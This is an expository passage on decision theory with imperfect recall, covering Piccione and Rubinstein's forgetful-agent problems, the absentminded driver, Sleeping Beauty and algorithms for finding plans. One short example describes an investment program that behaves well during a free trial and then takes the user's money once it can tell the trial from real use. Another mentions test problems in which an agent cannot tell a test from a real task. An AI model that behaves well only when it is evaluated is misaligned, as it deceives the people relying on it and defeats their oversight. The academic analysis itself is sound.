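Greta has three information sets: seeing red, seeing blue, and standing in front of the buttons. Because she won't know the colour at the buttons, her plan must use the same button for both colours. If she plans to press the right-hand button, she should stop on red and go on with blue, which is worth (2 + 4)/2 = 3. If she plans to press the left-hand button, the most she can get is 3 on red and nothing on blue, which is worth 1.5. So her best plan is to stop if she sees red, and to go on and press the right-hand button if she sees blue. Piccione and Rubinstein use a problem with this structure as their standard case of imperfect recall.

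Suppose the card is red. The plan prescribes stopping, which gives Greta 2, but she would rather go on and press left, which gives her 3. Her plan therefore fails the test for time consistency, which compares whole plans for the rest of the problem. Every other plan she has also fails, because passing would require 3 after red and 4 after blue, and no single button gives her both.

The earlier proof that the best plan passes the check fails at one step. It built a better plan by changing what the agent does at one information set and everywhere after it, while leaving the rest alone. For Greta, the new plan would be to press left after red and right after blue. It would be worth 3.5, but she can't follow it.

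### What Greta can change when she sees the card

If Greta goes on after seeing red, she will reach the buttons remembering her plan but not the card. Her plan was to go on only if the card was blue, so she will conclude that it was blue, press right, and get nothing.

The single-deviation check accounts for this because it changes only her present action. After red, stopping gives her 2, and going on would give her 0. After blue, going on gives her 4, and stopping would give her 0. At the buttons she is sure that the card was blue, so pressing left would give her 0 instead of 4. Her plan therefore passes the check at all three information sets.

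Unlike the single-deviation check, the test for time consistency lets Greta change her planned future actions. An agent with perfect recall who changes course will remember doing so and can act accordingly, but Greta won't remember. According to Piccione and Rubinstein, a complete model should specify when the agent makes her decisions and how much her knowledge at the card can influence what she does at the buttons. If Greta could wait until she had seen the card to choose a button, and somebody then held her to that choice, she could get 3.5.

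But an instruction that survives the distracting task is a kind of memory. If she sends herself "left" after red and "right" after blue, she can later infer the colour from the instruction. Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, objects to the stronger test for this reason. To change her plan successfully, the agent would need some way to change what she later believes, and adding one would make it a different decision problem.

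He finds the point even clearer when the agent is a team. Von Neumann and Morgenstern treated two bridge partners as one forgetful player, since the partners share an interest but can't see each other's cards. Suppose Greta sees the card and a partner presses the button. If she goes on after red, her partner will take this as a sign that the card was blue.

So the failed test gives Greta no reason to depart from her plan, because every departure open to her makes her worse off. She doesn't need a penalty like the fine Omar needed to keep waiting for the larger reward, but she would pay for a pencil to write down what she would otherwise forget.

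### Constrained time consistency

Battigalli proposes a test between these two, which he calls constrained time consistency. When the agent reconsiders her plan at an information set, she may change her present action and her actions at any information set that the plan would never reach. She must keep her planned actions at the other information sets that the plan does reach.

If she later reaches a point that her plan leads to, she will have no sign that she has departed from it, so she will act as planned. If she reaches a point that the plan rules out, she will know that something has changed.

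Ines's faulty plan, to launch today but drop the kettle after any survey report, passed a single-deviation check confined to the information sets the plan reaches. It fails Battigalli's test, which also lets her revise her response to the reports because the plan never reaches them.

Battigalli proves that his condition is equivalent to time consistency when the agent has perfect recall. He also proves that an optimal plan always satisfies the condition, however much the agent forgets. When there is no absentmindedness, the earlier proof still works because changing the action at one information set, along with actions at points the plan never reaches, always produces another plan that the agent could have chosen at the start.

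A plan can pass this check without being the best one. Suppose Greta plans to go on with red, stop on blue, and press left. At the buttons she is sure that the card was red, because she would have stopped on blue, so left is best. After red, going on gets her 3 and stopping gets her 2. After blue, she gets 0 whether she stops or goes on and presses left. This plan therefore also passes, although it is worth only 1.5. In Battigalli's own example, the best plan is worth 4, and an inferior plan that passes is worth 3.5.

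### Two actions that must match

The failure is easiest to see in a case without chance. Suppose Greta presses a left or right button in one room, forgets which one she pressed, and then presses a left or right button in a second room. She gets 2 if she presses right both times, 1 if she presses left both times, and 0 if her choices differ.

Her plan is to press left in both rooms. If she changes only her first action, she gets 0, because she will still press left in the second room. Once there, she infers from her plan that she pressed left before, so changing only her second action also gives her 0. The plan therefore passes the single-deviation check at both information sets, but it is worth half as much as pressing right twice. It also satisfies Battigalli's condition, because it reaches both rooms. It fails the test for time consistency, because under that test she can change both actions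 while she is in the first room.

Whether she could do this depends on whether she will remember in the second room that she has revised her plan. In the earlier problem, remembering a revised plan would have told her the colour of the card, but here there is no colour to learn. An agent could plausibly forget which button she pressed and still remember what she had decided to do. If she remembers only the original plan, she can't change it once she starts, so she has to find the better one beforehand by comparing whole plans.

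An agent can sometimes work out that she must have revised her plan. Suppose Greta can also stop before the first room and take 1.5. She plans to do this, and to press left if she ever finds herself in the second room. The single-deviation check passes this plan, because going on with the rest of the plan unchanged would give her at most 1. Battigalli's condition rejects it, because she may also change what she would do in the second room, and pressing right twice is worth 2. This assumes that in the second room she can work out that she must have pressed right in the first, since she would not have given up 1.5 to aim for 1.

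Battigalli discusses a case of this kind and concedes that the inference is not always so secure. If pressing left twice paid 1.8, Greta could reasonably give up the 1.5 under either plan, though she could still tell which plan was better. If it paid 2, she could not tell which button she had pressed.

### When forgetting is harmless

A plan can pass even the test for time consistency and still be inferior, as Piccione and Rubinstein show with a problem in which the agent does not know the order of events. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Greta visits a red room or a blue room first. She sees the colour of the room she is in but can't tell whether it is her first or her second. She gets 3 if she leaves from the first room, 0 if she leaves from the second, and 2 if she never leaves.

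If she plans never to leave, the room she is in is equally likely to be her first or her second. Leaving at once is therefore worth (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5. Staying, then leaving from the other room if she hasn't been there yet, is worth (0 + 2)/2 = 1. Both are worse than the 2 she gets by never leaving, so her plan passes the check. But a plan to leave from either room is worth 3, because she would always leave from the first one. Her plan passes because, when she checks it in the red room, she allows for having already stayed in the blue one, which she could have ruled out at the planning stage by choosing to leave from both.

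Piccione and Rubinstein give a condition that excludes such cases. If the paths to two decision points that the agent can't tell apart divide at a chance move, she must have passed through the same information sets on the way to both. Under this condition, and without absentmindedness, a plan is optimal if and only if it is time consistent (their Proposition 2).

Roughly, the agent may forget what she did but not what she knew about chance. The matching-buttons problem meets this condition because the paths to the two points Greta confuses split at her own choice. The card problem doesn't, because one path passes through "red" and the other through "blue". The two-room problem doesn't either, because she has already been through another room on one path but not on the other.

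Forgetting her own actions does the agent no harm because she can infer them from her plan. If Hanna can't remember whether she told her friend five or six, but knows that she planned to say five, she can conclude that she said five. This requires a plan without random choices, but Piccione and Rubinstein prove that an agent without absentmindedness never needs to randomise. The step that failed for Greta's cards then works again. It would require two different actions at one information set only if the plan could reach both of the points that the agent can't tell apart. When her own earlier choice separates those points, a plan without random choices can reach at most one of them.

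Computer scientists use a related condition called A-loss recall. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, 2016) describes it as tracing every loss of information to the player forgetting her own action. If she cannot tell two points in the game apart, then either her record of information sets and actions is the same at both, or the points follow different actions she took at the same earlier information set. Under this condition, forgetting does not rule out any pattern of behaviour that she could follow with a perfect memory.

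Čermák and colleagues report that time-consistent plans are the optimal ones in this class. They describe a time-consistent plan as one that plays the best action in each information set, but the result needs the stronger test. In the matching problem, which has A-loss recall, pressing left twice is the best action in each room given the other, yet it is not the optimal plan. If there is an opponent, the player may also want to randomise to avoid being predictable, and then she can no longer work out from her plan what she did.

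### Shangri-La

At the buttons, Greta uses her plan to work out what she has forgotten. *I'm certain that I went by the Mountains* retells a story by the philosopher Frank Arntzenius in which the agent has nothing like that plan to reason from. An ancient law allows you to enter Shangri-La only if, once inside, you no longer know which path you took. You and the guardians agree to toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, you will go by the mountains. If it lands tails, you will go by the sea, and at the gate the guardians will replace your memories of the sea with memories of the mountains.

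The coin lands heads. On the mountain path you are certain of this, and you walk through the gate with your memories untouched. But you would now have the same memories if you had come by the sea, so they no longer favour either path. The probability of heads given that you have mountain memories is

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5.

Arntzenius concludes that your credence should fall from 1 to 0.5. You foresaw the fall, and you made no mistake. Bayesian updating could not have produced this fall, because someone who is certain of a proposition stays certain of it whatever she learns. Reflection fails here too, since you know on the path that you will soon be less confident. You have imperfect recall because the point you have reached is in the same information set as a point with a different history, even though your memories are accurate and, in an everyday sense, you have forgotten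 nothing.

The effect on a plan is the same as with Greta's card. Suppose a stallholder inside the gate charges 6 for a ticket that pays 10 if you came by the mountains. On the mountain path you would like to buy one, since you are sure to gain 4. Inside, you value the ticket at 5 and refuse, even if you decided on the path to buy. Before the toss, you would have planned to refuse, because a plan to buy was worth 5 − 6 = −1. You could avoid this change of mind only by finding a stall outside the gate.

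Not everyone accepts the 0.5. In *Shangri La Variations*, Schwarz supposes that just before entering, you could decide how your beliefs will change at the gate, and that you want them to be as accurate as possible. You are confident that you came by the mountains and expect no surprising evidence, so you should plan to stay confident. If we measure inaccuracy by the squared distance from the truth, you currently expect an error of 0 from staying at 1, compared with 0.25 from moving to 0.5.

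The answer changes if someone chooses, before the toss, a single credence for everybody who will have mountain memories. Certainty would then have an expected error of 0.5, because it would be completely wrong half of the time, while a credence of 0.5 would have an error of 0.25. The two answers differ in the same way as the two tests of Greta's plan. Unlike Greta, who cannot settle her later choice of button from the card, Schwarz's traveller can settle her later state of mind from the path.

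*I'm certain that I went by the Mountains* treats the underlying question as whether belief should fit only one's present evidence or also one's past evidence. Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, lists the loss of evidence among many complaints about Bayesian updating that have led philosophers to propose a different rule. In a common version of that rule, you keep a fixed initial set of probabilities and condition them afresh on whatever evidence you now have, which gives 0.5 inside the gate. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2004), in *Stopping to Reflect*, dispute Arntzenius's use of such examples against the standard principles. One can also defend Bayesian updating by restricting it to learning, but then it doesn't cover someone who expects to forget.

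### What memory is worth

If Greta could remember the card, she would always go on, press left on red and right on blue, and get 3.5. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) defines the value of recall as what an agent can get with her memory restored, divided by what she can get without it. For Greta this is 3.5/3, or about 1.17.

Berker and colleagues restore the agent's memory by splitting each information set just enough to separate decision points with different histories of information sets and actions. The agent gets back everything she once knew but learns nothing new. For Hanna with the taxi rank, the value of recall is 8/7.6, or about 1.05. Without the taxi rank, the kiosk is not part of her recorded history, so the definition gives a value of 1. If we add a dummy choice with only one option at the kiosk, the value becomes 8/7. Berker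 and colleagues warn that such dummy choices can turn any lack of information into a loss of memory, so the measure depends on how we draw the tree.

The ratio also depends on where zero is set on the utility scale. If we add 10 to each of Greta's payoffs, her choices stay the same, but the ratio falls to 13.5/13, or about 1.04. The difference stays at 0.5. The ratio is therefore most informative when zero has a natural meaning, such as winning nothing.

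When there is no absentmindedness, memory can be valuable only if chance plays a part. Berker and colleagues derive an upper limit on the value of recall from the fact that a forgetful agent can always aim for a single outcome. Greta can aim for the 4 on blue, which she will get half of the time, so her expected payoff is at least 2. Her value of recall therefore can't exceed 3.5/2 = 1.75. Whatever her payoffs, it can't exceed 2, because the single chance move has two possible results. Some problems reach this kind of limit. If chance picks one of ten symbols and the agent must enter it twice, she always succeeds if she remembers it, but succeeds only one time in ten if she forgets it after the first entry.

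An agent on her own can't lose by remembering more if she plays optimally, because she can ignore what she remembers. When other players are involved, though, remembering more can hurt. In an example from the same paper, Alice considers letting an investment program handle her money after a free trial. If the program can't tell the trial from real use, cheating would risk exposure during the trial, so it cooperates and she trusts it. If it can tell, it will behave well until the trial ends and then take the money. Alice foresees this and declines to use it, which leaves both of them worse off than in the first case.

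### How large the value can be, and how hard it is to find

Greta's ratio of 1.17 depends on her particular payoffs. In *What You Earn from What You Learn*, Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) ask how large the ratio could be if the payoffs could take any non-negative values. They answer with a method from graph theory.

Each plan that the agent could follow with her memory restored can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each outcome the plan might lead to. Two dots are joined if no plan of the forgetful agent could lead to both, because they need different actions at the same information set. The graph's fractional chromatic number is the largest total weight the dots can have if any set in which no two dots are joined weighs at most 1. The value of recall is the highest such number among all these plans.

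Each weight is a payoff multiplied by the probability that chance allows it. An agent with a memory collects all of the weights, while a forgetful one can collect only the weights of dots that are not connected to each other. For Greta, the plan to press left on red and right on blue gives two connected dots, which can each weigh 1, so the value is 2. Her payoffs with and without a memory would have this ratio if the correct button paid 1 and everything else paid nothing, because she would get 1 with a memory and 0.5 without.

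The ratio of what an agent with a memory can win to what a forgetful agent can win need not be a whole number. Suppose chance picks one of five colours, arranged in a circle, at random, and the agent will forget which. Each pair of neighbouring colours shares a fork in the road where they require opposite turns. The agent scores 1 if she turns correctly at both of the chosen colour's forks, and 0 otherwise. If she forgets the colour, she can plan correct turns for two colours that are not neighbours, but never for three, so she wins at most two times in five. An agent with a memory always wins, so the ratio is 5/2.

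In general, Berker and colleagues show that the value lies between 1 and the number of possible outcomes. Deciding whether it reaches a given threshold is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, which computer scientists believe to be harder than NP. The problem is difficult because one has to find a plan for the agent with a memory and then show that every plan for the forgetful agent does much worse. Even estimating the value to within a factor close to the square root of the number of outcomes is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every problem.

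### Searching for a good plan

With fixed payoffs, finding the forgetful agent's best plan is NP-hard. Ines could solve her last choices first, but Greta can't choose a button until she knows which cards will bring her to the buttons. That depends on when she goes on, which depends on the button she will press. Greta has only three information sets, so she can list all eight plans, but with a hundred information sets and two actions at each, there would be about 10³⁰ plans.

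*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for such searches on 61 problems, the largest with millions of points in its tree. Some were random. Others resembled a game of Battleship in which the player forgets her misses, or involved an agent that can't tell whether it is in a test or a real task. Many of these involved absentmindedness, so plans may include random actions.

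The commercial program Gurobi searches for the best plan and, if it finishes, guarantees that its result is within a small tolerance of the best. The other methods look for a plan that passes the single-deviation check. Gradient descent here repeatedly adjusts all the probabilities in the direction that increases utility. AMSGrad is a version of gradient descent that adapts its step size. Regret matching keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done than the current mixture, and chooses actions in proportion to the positive totals.

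| Method | Problems on which it converged | Problems on which it matched the best value found |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| Regret matching+, a variant that resets negative totals to zero | 90.2% | 70.5% |

Tewolde and colleagues generally stopped a run after four hours. Gurobi failed to finish on trees with more than about 100,000 points, and on most kinds of problem its limit was nearer 20,000. On one small Battleship problem, Gurobi took 84 seconds to find a plan worth 13, which gradient descent found in 0.13 seconds. Gradient descent and AMSGrad had an advantage in the comparison because the researchers tried several settings for each and reported the best, while regret matching has no settings to adjust.

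These faster methods can stop at an inferior plan for the reason that Greta's matching problem illustrates. Let p and q be the probabilities that she presses right in the first and second rooms. Her expected utility is

2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q),

and raising p helps only if q is above one third. The same holds with p and q exchanged. If a search starts with both below one third, it will lower them until she always presses left, and stop at 1 instead of 2. A different starting point may lead to the better plan, but a search that has stopped can't tell which of the two it has found.

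On six smaller problems where Gurobi finished and the paper reports detailed results, the faster methods found plans as good as Gurobi's. They did worse on some of the random problems. In one with about 35,000 points, Gurobi ran out of time but had already found a plan worth 1.00, while a typical run of regret matching ended with one worth 0.92.

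## Checking a plan when the agent cannot tell whether it has already acted

When Greta reaches the buttons, she has forgotten the card, but she knows that she is there for the first time. An absentminded agent can't be sure even of that. In a problem that Piccione and Rubinstein made famous, a man sits in a bar planning his drive home along a motorway. The first exit leads into a dangerous area, which is worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, which is worth 4. If he passes both, he can't turn back and must spend the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

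### Planning in the bar

The two exits form one information set, so the driver's plan must treat them alike. If he plans to leave, he will leave at the first exit and get 0. If he plans to continue, he will end up at the motel and get 1. He can do better by tossing a coin at each exit. He then has a one-half chance of leaving at the first exit, a quarter chance of getting home and a quarter chance of reaching the motel, which is worth 1.25. More generally, if he continues with probability p at each exit, his plan is worth

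W(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is greatest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3.

The driver needs a fresh toss at each exit. If he tossed once in the bar and followed the result at both exits, he could get only a mixture of 0 and 1. Greta never needed to randomise, but Piccione and Rubinstein prove that in any problem with absentmindedness, some set of payoffs makes a random plan better than every fixed one. The driver's p is squared because he uses it at both exits. Tewolde and colleagues show that solving decision problems with imperfect recall is, in theory, equivalent to maximising polynomials of this kind.

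### The calculation at an exit

The driver sets off with this plan and comes to an exit. He reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips in three, so the one in front of him is the first with probability 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. Suppose he considers continuing with a different probability q, both here and at the next exit if there is one. If he is at the first exit, this is worth 4q − 3q², as it was in the bar. If he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − q) + q. Weighting these by 0.6 and 0.4 gives

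V(q) = 1.6 + 1.2q − 1.8q².

| Probability of continuing | Value in the bar | Value at an exit, if he has followed the 2/3 plan so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 1.6 |
| 4/9 | 1.19 | 1.78 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.6 |

The best plan fails the time consistency test because switching to a probability of 1/3 looks better by 0.2. Leaving for certain is worth 1.6, which is no more than the plan is worth.

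If the driver has no coin, his best plan is to continue. Under that plan, any exit he sees is equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving is worth 2 and continuing is worth 1. But if he would leave for this reason, he would have left at the first exit he reached. He must therefore be at the first exit, where he should continue, and the argument for leaving then applies again.

Piccione and Rubinstein's principle implies that the agent doesn't need to reexamine his plan, but when he does, it seems he should change it.

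If he follows the original plan on 900 trips, he leaves at the first exit 300 times, gets home 200 times and reaches the motel 400 times, for a total payoff of 1,200, or 4/3 per trip. He visits the first exit 900 times and the second 600 times. If we write the trip's final payoff next to each visit, we count every trip home or to the motel twice, so the payoffs add up to 2,400 over 1,500 visits, an average of 1.6. The plan looks better at an exit than in the bar because all the trips that end well visit both exits.

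The figure of 1.8 comes from the same way of counting. On the 900 visits to the first exit, switching to 1/3 for the rest of the trip is worth 1. On the 600 visits to the second, it is worth 3. The total is 2,700 over 1,500 visits, or 1.8 per visit. But he reaches the second exit 600 times only because he used the old plan at the first. If he switches whenever he sees an exit, he will reach the second only 300 times, and his trips will be worth 1 each. Greta did something similar in the red room when she allowed for having already stayed in the blue one.

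### The only time-consistent plan

To find a plan that passes, we need a probability p that the driver would still choose when his belief about where he is comes from p itself. That belief is 1/(1 + p) for the first exit and p/(1 + p) for the second. If he changes to q from here on, the value is

[ (4q − 3q²) + p(4 − 3q) ] / (1 + p).

This is greatest when 4 − 6q − 3p = 0. Setting q equal to p gives 4 = 9p, so the only time-consistent plan is to continue with probability 4/9. In the bar, this plan is worth 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than the best plan or tossing a fair coin.

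Here, unlike with perfect recall, the plan selected by either test fails the other. A driver who wanted a plan he would never wish to revise would have to give up about 0.15 in expected payoff when choosing it before setting off.

### Changing only the present action

The calculation above assumes that the driver can decide at one exit what he will do at the next. According to *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997), Aumann, Hart and Perry deny this. They hold that a driver at one exit can determine only what he does there, and that he knows whatever reasoning applies at one exit must also apply at the other. They therefore use the single-deviation check, which they call action-optimality.

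To apply this check, an absentminded agent takes its beliefs from the plan, as before. For each action that the plan might use at the present information set, the agent asks whether another action would be better now. It assumes that it follows the plan at every other time, including any later visit to the same information set.

Suppose the driver will continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit. If he leaves now, he gets 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 on average. If he is at the first exit and continues, he will leave at the second with probability 1/3, so continuing is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. If he is at the second exit, continuing is worth 1. Overall, continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, the same as leaving. Any mixture of the two actions is also worth 1.6, so the plan passes the check.

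Only the plan to continue with probability 2/3 passes this check. If the agent continues with probability r at the other exit, leaving now is worth 4r/(1 + r) and continuing is worth (4 − 2r)/(1 + r). Continuing is therefore better when r is below 2/3, and leaving is better when r is above 2/3.

Piccione and Rubinstein prove that an optimal plan always passes this check. The driver's case shows why. Raising p slightly at only the first exit changes the plan's value at a rate of 4 − 3p, and raising it at only the second changes it at a rate of −3p. At the best plan, these rates must cancel, and at p = 2/3 they are 2 and −2. The single-deviation check adds the same two effects, because the driver's belief weights each exit by how often he reaches it.

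The check can also approve a plan that fails the test for time consistency, even if the plan involves no randomising. Piccione and Rubinstein give an example that we can picture as a corridor with two identical junctions and then a switch. Going straight on twice and setting the switch up is worth 1, going straight on once, then turning and setting the switch down is worth 3, and everything else is worth 0. The agent can't tell the junctions apart, or tell at the switch which way it came. Its best plan is to go straight on and set the switch up. At a junction, it thinks it is equally likely to be at the first or the second, so turning and setting the switch down seems to be worth 1.5. But if it changes only its present action, it will still set the switch up, and turning will get it nothing.

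Researchers now also apply the check to games with more than one player. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) calls a plan that passes it a CDT equilibrium, after causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it would bring about. If players can randomise, every game with imperfect recall has at least one such equilibrium. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) puts a player in the driver's position, responding to offers without knowing how many she has already received. The player making the offers may also randomise, so the responder doesn't know which driver's problem she faces. Her best plan beforehand is again her best plan when an offer arrives, so the analyst can find equilibria without working out her beliefs about the date.

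### Objections to holding the other exit fixed

Suppose the driver plans to leave at every exit. When he sees one, he is certain it is the first. *Imperfect-Recall Games* shows that the single-deviation check then compares leaving now, which gives him 0, with continuing now and leaving at the next exit as planned, which gets him home with a payoff of 4. The check therefore rejects his plan, which is the correct result, since the plan is worth 0. But no plan can guarantee him 4, and any reason to continue at this exit applies equally at the next.

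Aumann and colleagues had dismissed the idea of controlling a future exit as a kind of wizardry. Piccione and Rubinstein ask in reply what "mysterious psychic process" convinces the driver that changing his action now tells him nothing about what he will do later in identical circumstances. They find it plausible to assume either that the change carries over or that it does not, and they see no compelling reason to allow only one of these assumptions.

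Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, raises a different difficulty. The driver has a reason to stay with 2/3 only if he is sure that he uses 2/3 at the other exit. But if he is sure of that, every option he has now is worth 1.6, including leaving for certain. He would be indifferent at the other exit too, so it is unclear why he should be sure that he uses 2/3 there. Aumann and colleagues can answer that he settled this in the bar, since they hold that an absentminded driver can coordinate his actions only at the planning stage. On this answer, the check gives the driver no reason to depart from 2/3, but his only reason to follow it is that he chose it earlier.

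The result also depends on whether the driver can randomise. If he can't, both of his plans fail the check. When he plans to continue, leaving now is worth 2 instead of 1, and when he plans to leave, continuing once is worth 4 instead of 0. Aumann and colleagues considered this version of the problem uninteresting. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that the paradox is strongest here, because a definition of rational choice should not require a randomising device to always be available.

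Itzhak Gilboa avoids the question of control by replacing the driver with two agents. Chance decides which of them acts at the first exit, and each takes the other's behaviour as given. If they behave alike, they must continue with probability 2/3, as the driver planned. But the game has a second equilibrium, in which one agent always continues and the other always leaves. They get home whenever the one who continues acts first, so the expected payoff is 2, more than a single absentminded driver can achieve. Piccione and Rubinstein also doubt that anyone would see the drive as a game between two selves who might each be the first to act.

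### A button on the dashboard

Aumann and colleagues complained that nobody had described an explicit scenario in which the paradox arises. Piccione and Rubinstein responded with a computer program. At each exit, it calculates the rational probability of continuing and prompts the driver to type Y or N. If he types Y, it continues with that probability at this exit. If he types N, it erases itself and installs another program, which continues with some fixed probability from then on.

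A rational driver can have a reason to type N even when the first program already gives the rational answer, although intuitively he should always type Y. Suppose the first program continues with probability 2/3, the replacement would continue with probability 1/3, and the driver believes that he typed Y at any earlier exit. By the calculation above, typing Y is worth 1.6 and typing N is worth 1.8. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that only a program that continues with probability 4/9 would never give him a reason to type N, whatever the replacement. They add that it would be easy to find another test that this program would fail.

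The N key really does give the driver control over the next exit, but it also changes what he could have planned in the bar. If he types N with probability n whenever the program asks, his trip is worth

n + (1 − n) × (2/3) × (2 + n).

Typing N a quarter of the time is worth 1.375, more than always typing Y (4/3) or always typing N (1). So a driver who knew about the key would have planned to use it sometimes, and the intuition that he should always type Y is wrong even in the bar. As Battigalli argued in Greta's case, a new way to control later actions creates a new decision problem, so we should not judge the old plan by the new options.

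### Counting visits or counting journeys

The driver's 0.6 is the share of his exit visits that would be to the first exit if he made the trip many times. Piccione and Rubinstein use this rule of counting visits in most of their analysis, but they also consider a rule that counts whole journeys. Under the second rule, the driver gives each journey the probability it had when he was in the bar, then divides that probability equally between the exits on the journey. The journey to the dangerous area has probability 1/3 and includes only the first exit. The journeys home and to the motel have a total probability of 2/3, and each includes both exits. He therefore believes that he is at the first exit with probability 1/3 + (1/2)(2/3) = 2/3.

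The same disagreement arises in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday, toss a fair coin, and wake her on Monday. If the coin landed tails, they then erase her memory of waking and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes up, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Counting awakenings, as the philosopher Adam Elga recommends, gives one third, while counting whole runs of the experiment, as David Lewis does, gives one half. Philosophers call the two camps thirders and halfers. In *Sleeping Beauty and the absent-minded driver* (2010), Baratgin and Walliser put both problems into one framework and conclude that the driver's case supports Elga.

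Piccione and Rubinstein's argument against counting journeys uses a problem with the same structure as Beauty's. Suppose someone offers her a bet each time she wakes that wins $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. A halfer values the bet at 5 cents and accepts it, while a thirder declines. The halfer wins $1.10 once if the coin landed heads but loses $1 twice if it landed tails, so accepting every time costs her 45 cents on average.

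In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) defend counting visits with an example that involves no plan. A passenger sits in a car that leaves the motorway at each exit with probability 1/2. He can't tell the exits apart and has no control over the car. At the start, and again at each exit, someone offers him a ticket for $30 that pays $100 if the car passes both exits. At the start, the chance of this is 1/4, so he expects to lose $5 and refuses. At an exit, he thinks he is at the first with probability 2/3, so the chance that the car passes both is 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. He expects to gain $3.33, so he buys the ticket.

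Buying a ticket at every exit is a good policy, with an average gain of $5. Half the time he buys one ticket and loses $30, a quarter of the time he buys two and loses $60, and a quarter of the time he buys two and makes $140. This is consistent with his not buying at the start, even though he knew then that he would reach an exit. He would always hold a ticket bought at the start, but he buys the ticket at the second exit only when the car has already passed the first.

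Critics of counting visits can point out that a trader could profit from the change in how much the driver values his trip. Grove and Halpern observed that the driver would consider 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip while he is in the bar, but would refuse it at the first exit. Schwarz describes how someone could buy one of the driver's coins before he sets off and sell it back to him at a profit on the road. A trader could do the same with the whole trip, paying the driver 1.4 in the bar for whatever he ends up with. At the first exit, where the driver values it at 1.6, the trader could sell it back for 1.5 and make 0.1 without risk.

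But if the driver knows that the trader waits only at the first exit, he can infer from the offer where he is, so he will value the trip at 4/3 and refuse. If the trader instead offers a new claim on the trip's payoff at every exit, buying for 1.5 is a good deal. Over 900 trips, the driver pays 2,250 for 1,500 claims and collects 2,400. The trick works only on someone who ignores how the offer came about, which was also the mistake in the die example. The bet against the halfer involves no such mistake, but it costs her money because she places it twice when the coin lands tails. In each case, the best betting odds depend on how many bets there will be, which may not settle what the agent should believe.

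The choice of rule matters for the single-deviation check. If the driver is two thirds confident that he is at the first exit, leaving now is worth 4/3 and continuing is worth 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 = 5/3. The best plan then fails even this check, so Aumann and colleagues' solution requires counting visits.

Schwarz argues that halfers can rescue the plan if they also revise the chance of continuing from the first exit. A journey that reaches both exits counts at two places, so only part of its probability belongs to the first. A halfer who follows the 2/3 plan therefore thinks that, if he is at the first exit, he will continue with probability 1/2. The chance of getting home is then 1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/9, as it was in the bar. Every other plan that he might use at both exits also keeps the value it had in the bar. But this requires a strange belief. If the driver were told that he is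 at the first exit, and held a device that will make him continue two times in three, he would expect to continue only half the time, whereas a thirder would expect to continue two thirds of the time.

### Whether seeing an exit changes anything

Joseph Halpern keeps the ordinary calculation but restricts when the driver may replan. In his account, an agent reconsiders its plan only the first time it reaches an information set, so a driver reviewing his plan can assume he is at the first exit. His calculation is then the same as the one he made in the bar, and 2/3 remains the best probability. Piccione and Rubinstein find the assumption hard to understand. A driver who wants to change his plan might infer that he is at the first exit, because he would have changed it at the first opportunity. But if he reviews the plan and decides to keep it, he has no such evidence and could just as well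 be at the second.

The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz takes a different approach in *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003). He agrees that the driver values his plan differently because circumstances have changed, even though the driver expected this all along. In the bar, the driver could still carry out the whole plan. At an exit, he may already have passed the first one, in which case he can carry out only the rest. Rabinowicz concludes that the driver only appears to be in danger of having a reason to abandon his plan, and he considers this diagnosis close to that of Aumann and colleagues. This difference in what the driver can still carry out explains why the plan's value can go from 4/3 to 1.6 without any mistake. Explaining why he should not then take the apparent 1.8 still requires an account of what he controls.

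All of these responses accept that the driver learns nothing at the exit, since he knew he would see one. But one can argue that he does learn something. Divide the night into two periods. In the first, he comes to the first exit. In the second, he either comes to the second exit or is already driving through the dangerous area. When he sees an exit, he can rule out the last possibility. Suppose he begins by treating the two periods as equally likely whichever journey he is on, and then updates by Bayes's rule. The journey to the dangerous area loses half its weight, while the other journeys keep all of theirs. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his trip is now worth

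(8p − 6p²)/(1 + p).

This reaches its maximum of about 1.67 at p = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53, compared with 1.6 for the original plan. Schwarz derives the same formula for a driver who counts visits and takes his present choice as a sign of what he chooses at the other exit. Switching to 1/3 no longer looks attractive, because the driver's belief about his location now changes with the probability he is considering.

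A betting argument supports this way of updating. Suppose the driver follows the 2/3 plan and remains two thirds confident at each exit that he will avoid the dangerous area. In the bar, he would accept a bet that wins 1.9 if he avoids it and loses 3 if he doesn't. At each exit, he would accept a bet that loses 1 if he avoids it and wins 2.1 if he doesn't. Together, these bets lose whether or not he avoids the area. If he avoids it, he wins 1.9 and loses 1 at each of the two exits, for a net loss of 0.1. If he doesn't, he loses 3 and wins 2.1 at the one exit he reaches, for a net loss of 0.9. With the update described above, he would be 80 per cent confident at each exit and would refuse the bet offered there.

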